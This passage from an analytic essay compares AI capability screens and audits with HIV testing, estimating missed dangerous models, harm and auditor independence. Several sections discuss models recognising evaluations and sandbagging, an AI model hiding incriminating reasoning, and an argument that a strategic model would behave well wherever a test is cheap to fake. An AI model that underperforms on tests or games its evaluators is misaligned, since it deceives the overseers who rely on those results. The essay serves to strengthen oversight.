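corrected sensitivity = positives confirmed ÷ (positives confirmed + misses found ÷ share of negatives audited)

The correction is unstable when the audits find few misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer among the 40 normal scans instead of five would have raised the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 87%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%. AI developers would have even fewer cases. Over ten years, the developer in the 40-release example would confirm about 11 dangerous models among those the screen flagged, while three would pass, since the screen's true sensitivity is 80%. If the developer audited a random tenth of the 260 models that passed, it would have a 75% chance of finding none of the three and estimating the sensitivity at 100%. If it found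 one, the estimate would drop to about 53%.

Random audits are therefore a poor way for one company to measure sensitivity, and planted flaws or known dangerous models are better. Random audits are more useful for setting an upper limit on the share of passed models that are dangerous, although the limit falls slowly as clean audits accumulate. Ten clean audits put the limit at 26%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The developer has to fix the number of audits in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the limit invalid.

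The limit also covers only the dangers that the audit can detect. If the audit catches half of dangerous models, 10 clean results are compatible with 52% of the passed models being dangerous. If the audit misses every dangerous model that the screen misses, the random audits will find nothing, no matter how many the developer pays for.

Auditors have to examine passed models as thoroughly as flagged ones. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a screen looks more accurate than it is when doctors check positive results with a better test than they use for negatives. In one study of lung scans, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray test of the blood vessels, and researchers relied on other evidence for the other 74. A developer will overestimate its screen's accuracy in the same way if it gives flagged models a month of expert attention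 but only waits to see whether passed models cause trouble.

The audit sample should also consist of passed AI models as people actually use them, with the same tools and settings, because models that perform alike on ordinary data can perform very differently in practice. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studied prediction models that stand in for laboratory experiments when researchers choose new designs. Two of them had nearly identical error rates on ordinary data, about 25%, but when used to choose designs, one never failed and the other always did.

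### From missed models to harm

JPAC points out that its estimate is not the risk of infecting a patient, because it counts infectious donations that the tests miss. A count of missed AI models is similarly one step short of harm. A rough estimate of the harm is:

expected harm a year = models missed a year × time until discovery × harm per unit of time

The invented figures used earlier for the cost of restrictions put the expected harm from an unrestricted dangerous model at $20 million a week. If a missed model stays in use for 31 weeks, about the seven months that a screen with a cut-off four times too high would allow, the results are:

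| Testing scheme | Audits a year | Missed a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit all 40 | 40 | 0.10 | $60 million |
| Audit 10, screen 30, audit positives | 14 | 0.39 | $240 million |
| Audit 14 at random, leave 26 untested | 14 | 1.34 | $830 million |

At the earlier prices of $400,000 for an audit and $20,000 for a screen, replacing the audits saves just under $10 million a year but adds about $180 million in expected harm. The savings would exceed the harm only if people discovered the models the screen missed within 12 days on average. The assumed chance of disaster is very uncertain, but the harm would still exceed the savings if that chance were ten times lower, though not if it were 100 times lower.

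However, the same screen is well worth buying for a developer that can find enough auditors for only 14 audits. Without it, that developer would leave 26 of its 40 models untested. The screens cost $600,000 a year and reduce the expected harm by about $590 million. Even if the chance of disaster were 100 times lower, they would be worth nearly ten times what they cost.

Multiplying by time assumes that harm builds up steadily, which suits a model that gives many people a little help with fraud better than it suits sudden disasters. The attack on Hugging Face spread within hours, so discovering a missed model in one month instead of seven might make little difference to a single attack. For such harms, an estimate based on the chance of a disaster before discovery and the damage from one disaster is better than one based on average harm per week.

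### What a residual-risk statement should disclose

JPAC gives its estimate in a five-page statement, along with the length of the window, the infection rates and the uncertainty. It also names what the estimate leaves out, such as hepatitis E, for which the usual method would be unreliable. AI developers could publish something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, recommends that Nvidia publish probability and severity scores for different risks and justify them.

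A statement for the developer in the 40-release example might look like this, with some further invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | 40 releases in one year, one capability threshold, no internal prototypes |
| Tests | 10 direct audits, 30 screens, 4 audits of positives |
| Screen's sensitivity | 80%, from 16 of 20 known positives (95% interval 56% to 94%) |
| Audit's sensitivity | 95%, an expert judgement that nobody has tested |
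| Prevalence | 5%, assumed |
| Shared weaknesses | The same AI model grades the screen and part of the audit |
| Estimated misses | 0.39 a year (0.18 to 0.72, allowing only for uncertainty about the screen) |
| Extra random audits of passed models | 10, all clean |
| Dangerous share of passed models | Estimate 1.2%, upper limit from random audits 26% |
| Time until discovery | 7 months, assumed |
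| Harm | No estimate, because there are no data |
| Events that cancel the statement | A new version of the screen, new tools, further training |

Readers need both figures for the dangerous share because they rest on different evidence. The 1.2% depends on every assumption in the example, including a guessed prevalence. The 26% assumes only that the audited models were chosen at random and that an audit would have found a dangerous model. A company that published only the 1.2% would seem to know much more than it does.

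*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, makes a similar distinction in an example about a customer-service agent. It records the risk of an excessive refund as at most 6% per forced attempt and labels that "an upper bound, not an estimate". It gives no number for harm from the refund policy itself, because there are no outcome data. It also lists insurance as a transfer of risk, since a payout doesn't prevent harm.

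The statement should give the number of independent cases as well as the number of test runs. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent never broke a particular rule in testing. Counting the 114 separate tasks gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the violation rate, whereas counting every repeated run as independent would have given 0.66%.

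Companies' existing reports are often hard to interpret in this respect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined tests on which developers reported zero or nearly zero successes. An Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, while a Google report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Some results gave no total, so readers could not tell whether 0% meant none out of ten or none out of a thousand.

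JPAC also prints its earlier estimates beside the new one, so readers can see that the UK's HIV figure doubled. AI developers should do this too, and recalculate the old figures whenever they change the screen or the threshold. Otherwise a fall in the reported risk might reflect only a change in method.

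## Where the comparison with HIV testing fails

A residual-risk statement for AI can use JPAC's layout, but its numbers depend on assumptions that hold for HIV and may not for AI. For example, the virus can't recognise a test, and a laboratory earns the same fee whatever the result. The effect of a failed assumption depends on which number it makes unreliable, because a developer can correct some of the numbers but has to work around the others.

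### Models that recognise a test

The sensitivity of an HIV self-test rises in the weeks after infection and then levels off at about 92%, but an AI screen's sensitivity could rise and then fall as models become more capable. A stronger model scores higher if it tries its best, but it may also be better at recognising a test and deliberately underperforming on it. The figures below are invented.

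| Model's ability | Chance that its best effort passes the cut-off | Chance that it holds back | Screen's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dangerous level | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 times the dangerous level | 70% | 5% | 67% |
| 4 times | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| 8 times | 99% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the screen misses half of the most dangerous models. The estimate of how long a danger stays hidden is also less reliable, because it depends on the screen catching a more capable successor to any model it misses.

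Recognition is the easier half to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which from ordinary use (333). Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in all three commercial families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

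That is only two or three models per family, and the newest of them, such as GPT-5.4, are older than Astra. Small gaps between models also mean little, because the choice of AI system used to produce the ordinary-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in answers, enough to change the rankings. Still, the trend is the same in every family, and it is bad for anyone who relies on cheap tests.

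These scores are best read as an upper limit, because the researchers asked directly, and a model that isn't asked might never consider the question. A lower limit comes from counting how often models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite two findings from 2025. In an Apollo Research study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that the share rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

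Recognising a test makes a model's capability score less accurate only if the model also holds back. There is little evidence that current models do this of their own accord. Astra sandbagged undetected when OpenAI told it to, but this is weak evidence that it would do so without being told. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The lower count is reassuring, but it includes only what OpenAI's checks noticed, so it is weaker evidence about a model that is better at hiding things.

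### How well auditors detect sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could identify models trained to underperform under certain conditions. One team prepared five models, two of them trained this way. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

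This result comes from one team and a handful of models, all built from the same base model, so it shouldn't be treated as a sensitivity figure. The first team also set out to fool the testers, which developers don't normally do, so the contest is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary audit. But it shows that a few weeks of skilled work can fail completely. The false accusations are as troubling as the miss, because a developer that gets three false alarms for each true one will soon start ignoring them all.

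The same study found a promising remedy, which was to train a model briefly on a single correct answer to a test question. This brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models had been sandbagging. That hardly matters for a capability screen, because the developer wants to know what the model can do, and the score after training shows this whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

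Testers may recover hidden abilities more easily from models that researchers have trained to underperform than from a model that hides them to serve its own goals. Training on a different task from the one in the test didn't work, so testers need a correct answer for each kind of task, and for some dangerous abilities nobody has one that is safe to use. Where a correct answer exists, though, adding this step to a screen takes few extra resources, and a developer that skips it should have a good reason.

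### Whether a full audit suffers less

A full audit should have an advantage over a cheap screening test if costly, realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. Vojta argues in a blog post that a capable, strategic model hostile to its developer's aims could judge a situation by how much it would cost to fake. It would behave well in anything cheap to stage, which includes nearly every benchmark. An expensive simulation would be more convincing. But the highest-stakes situations, such as real research on next-generation AI inside a company, would cost too much to imitate at all, so even a good audit would leave out the cases that matter most.

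The argument is conditional, and Vojta doesn't claim that such a model is likely. The step from "important" to "too expensive to fake" is also a conjecture, and the post presents it as one.

 

Li and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best score for recognising tests was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on agent tasks. Full audits favour long agent tasks, which were easier to recognise. Vojta's post suggests that this is because each added detail is another chance for something not to fit. Spending more on an elaborate imitation may therefore help less than it seems to.

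A full audit's main advantage over a cheap screen is probably access. Auditors can train the model, examine its internal activity and read records of its work for real users or staff. Those records show how the model tends to behave outside tests. They are less useful for finding out what it could do, which auditors can investigate by training it. A cheap screen usually includes neither the records nor the training. If a developer denies auditors both, the audit is likely to miss the same models as the screen, so paying for it adds little.

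Developers can also measure how easily models recognise each screen as a test and publish the result next to the score, as Li and colleagues recommend. A pass should count for less if models nearly always recognise the test than if they can't distinguish it from ordinary work.

### Few models, each in many copies

HIV programmes test so many people that the number of infections they miss is usually close to the expected number. If 1,000 people with HIV take a self-test with 92% sensitivity, it will miss about 80 of them, and nearly always between 63 and 97. If 1,000 companies all use the same dangerous AI model, and that model has been through a screen with the same sensitivity, the expected number of companies with an undetected dangerous model is also 80. But the actual number will be either zero, with a 92% chance, or 1,000, with an 8% chance.

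The sensitivity is unchanged, but the expected number of misses no longer holds, and so neither does the expected harm. The inputs from the example with 40 releases a year also give the chance of at least one disaster.

| Testing scheme | Average harm a year | Chance of a disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Audit all 40 | $60 million | 0.3% |
| Audit 10, screen 30, audit positives | $240 million | 1.2% |
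| Audit 14 at random, leave 26 untested | $830 million | 4.1% |

The $240 million annual cost is an average. Nearly every year costs nothing, and a very rare one costs $200 billion, which is more than most companies could pay. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If five developers used the mixed scheme, the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 6%, compared with 1.5% if all five audited everything.

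A regulator can deal with this by limiting the chance of a disaster instead of the average harm. Suppose the limit is 0.5% per developer per decade. Under the mixed scheme, the screen would then need a sensitivity of about 96%. To demonstrate that, a developer would have to test the screen on nearly 70 models known to be dangerous, and the screen would have to detect all of them. No developer has close to that many, so developers would have to audit more models instead.

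HIV programmes can also learn from the infections that self-tests miss, because most are diagnosed later. An AI developer might first learn that a screening test missed something when the model causes a disaster. Smaller incidents do give some warning, as when the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to change its procedures, but developers cannot count on one coming first.

A developer that releases only two or three new frontier models a year could give each one a month of expert attention, which no health service could do for every person. This is another reason to keep full audits for the most capable and most widely used models.

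### Capability as a matter of degree

A person either has HIV or doesn't, although infectiousness varies, but no such natural boundary separates dangerous AI capabilities from safe ones. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to "many well-protected systems", so people have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "well-protected".

Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence all depend on where that threshold is. If the abilities of 100 models follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, about 16 of them are above a threshold of 50. For the same 100 models, about 7 are above a threshold of 55 and about 31 are above a threshold of 45.

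A single sensitivity figure also doesn't show how far above the threshold the dangerous models are. Suppose the threshold and the screen's cut-off are both 50, and scores vary around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of 5. The harm figures are invented.

| True ability | Harm per week | Chance of a miss | Chance of a miss if the strongest model holds back half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
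| 51 | $1 million | 42% | 42% |
| 55 | $5 million | 16% | 16% |
| 65 | $50 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average share of models missed | | 19% | 36% |
| Share of total harm missed | | 2% | 47% |

If every model performs as well as it can on the screen, this difference from HIV helps the screen. The screen misses a fifth of the dangerous models, but these account for only 2% of the harm because most of them are borderline. That advantage disappears if the strongest model sometimes deliberately underperforms, so sandbagging is the more serious of the two problems.

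The table also shows how a developer can overestimate its screen's sensitivity. If it calibrates the screen on models far above the threshold, it will measure a high sensitivity, but the next model to cross the threshold will probably cross it narrowly and be harder to detect. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias. It also affects accuracy estimates for HIV kits when researchers test them mainly on long-established infections.

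Developers can address this problem by separating the measurement from the decision. A developer can publish the score and its margin of error, set the threshold before anyone sees the score, and weight each possible miss by the harm it would do. It can also vary the strength of its safeguards so that not everything depends on one yes-or-no verdict. For example, OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Developers will still need some cut-off for stronger measures, and a company under pressure to launch will be tempted to move it.

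### Companies that choose and pay their auditors

Someone who takes an HIV test usually wants an accurate result, but an AI company facing an audit may prefer a particular result and often has ways to influence it. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information are typically done under individual contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

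Commercial pressure threatens the audit's sensitivity because it pushes mistakes towards clearing the model. In the 40-release example, suppose that a narrow scope and a friendly auditor lower that sensitivity from 95% to 70%. Auditing everything would then miss 0.60 dangerous models a year instead of 0.10, and the mixed scheme would miss 0.81 instead of 0.39. The gap between the two schemes narrows from 0.29 to 0.21, so a developer that replaces poor audits with screens gives up less than one that replaces good ones. But both schemes miss more dangerous models when audits are poor, which is an argument for better audits.

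Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Accenture also makes money by helping organisations deploy AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

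The arrangement with METR involves no payment. In its October statement, Anthropic said evaluators need independence and should hold no equity in the company they assess. The IT之家 news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) adds that six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

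*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before those terms, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

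The terms partly answer this, because an evaluator that takes no money and can publish without permission is in a much stronger position than a paid consultant under a private contract. But the objection about revocable access still stands. Large banks can't dismiss the examiners whom regulators place in them, so Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators with those examiners fails on this point.

Only a law can change that, and California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, doesn't. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires a state agency to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These may take payment at market rates from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control their conclusions. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing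 an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. Amendments in August made this explicit and removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards. The software industry association BSA welcomed these changes. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This weakens the incentives to get an audit and to look for a lenient auditor.

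A companion law, AB 1405, goes a little further. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and that unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits from then on. A new Illinois law goes further still by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

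An independent auditor can still use a weak test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A regulator therefore needs evidence about both the auditor's independence and the reliability of its tests. It could have each auditor examine a few models with planted flaws, without saying which models they are, and publish the results. These would show whether an auditor had become too lenient, regardless of who paid it.

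### Safeguards compared with HIV treatment

A diagnosis is useful because of what happens after it. In the national HIV model, diagnosed men cause 71% fewer new infections than men who don't know they have a chronic infection, even though a third of diagnosed men don't have the virus under control.

AI safeguards have no comparable record, but the earlier cost calculations assumed that each detection prevents 100% of the harm. The table relaxes that assumption for the mixed scheme, which detects 1.61 dangerous models a year and misses 0.39. It assumes that people use both the detected and the missed models for 31 weeks.

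| Share of harm that safeguards prevent | Yearly harm from missed models | Yearly harm from detected models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $240 million | $0 |
| 95% | $240 million | $50 million |
| 70% | $240 million | $300 million |

If safeguards prevent less than about 76% of the harm, the detected models do more damage than the missed ones, and the developer should improve its safeguards before improving its screen.

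The evidence on Astra is encouraging but recent. With standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept attack. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, someone who tried 29 times would have about even odds of succeeding at least once, so the figure is reassuring only if OpenAI also notices people who keep trying. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is misbehaving, and it retests Astra against methods that have defeated its safeguards before. None of these measures has yet faced years of determined attacks, whereas doctors have followed people on HIV drugs for decades.

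AI companies also have less motive to follow up than HIV patients do. HIV treatment keeps the patient healthy, which helps explain why 89% of newly diagnosed people start it. Safeguards cost a company money, drive away customers, and mostly benefit other people. A calculation that uses the follow-up rate from HIV will therefore be too optimistic unless a regulator enforces the follow-up.

The difference is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anybody can then copy them, run them without the developer's safeguards and train the model further. A later positive test does not affect the copies already in circulation. In the harm formula, the length of time people keep using the model therefore replaces the time until discovery. If that is five years instead of 31 weeks, the expected harm from one missed model rises from $620 million to $5.2 billion.

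A screen shouldn't replace a full audit before an irreversible decision such as publishing a model. If 5% of models are dangerous, as before, screening a model and auditing it only if it tests positive leaves a 1.2% chance of publishing a dangerous one unnoticed, compared with 0.25% after a direct audit. At the figures above, auditing directly costs about $330,000 more but prevents about $49 million in expected harm. It would still be worth the cost if the chance of disaster were 100 times lower.

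### What still holds

Using a screen to supplement audits survives nearly all of these objections, because a screen that replaces no audits can be useful even if it performs very badly. Take the developer that can audit only 14 of its 40 models, and suppose that sandbagging has cut its screen's sensitivity to 10%. Screening the other 26 models and auditing the positives would cost about $1.6 million a year. It would find one dangerous model every eight years, which at the assumed harm is worth about $77 million a year if safeguards then work. The developer would need to find auditors for two or three extra positives a year, and it must not treat the models that pass the screen as safe.

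The harm from delay doesn't depend on biology either, only on whether damage can occur while people wait. If the expected harm is $20 million a week, each month between a true positive and the first restriction adds about $87 million. When a model's weights are about to be published, a delay of even one day can make the result useless.

Counting missed cases matters more for AI than for HIV, because fewer of them become apparent on their own. If a developer is worried about sandbagging, its known positives should include models trained to underperform on purpose, and it should test both its screen and its auditors on them.
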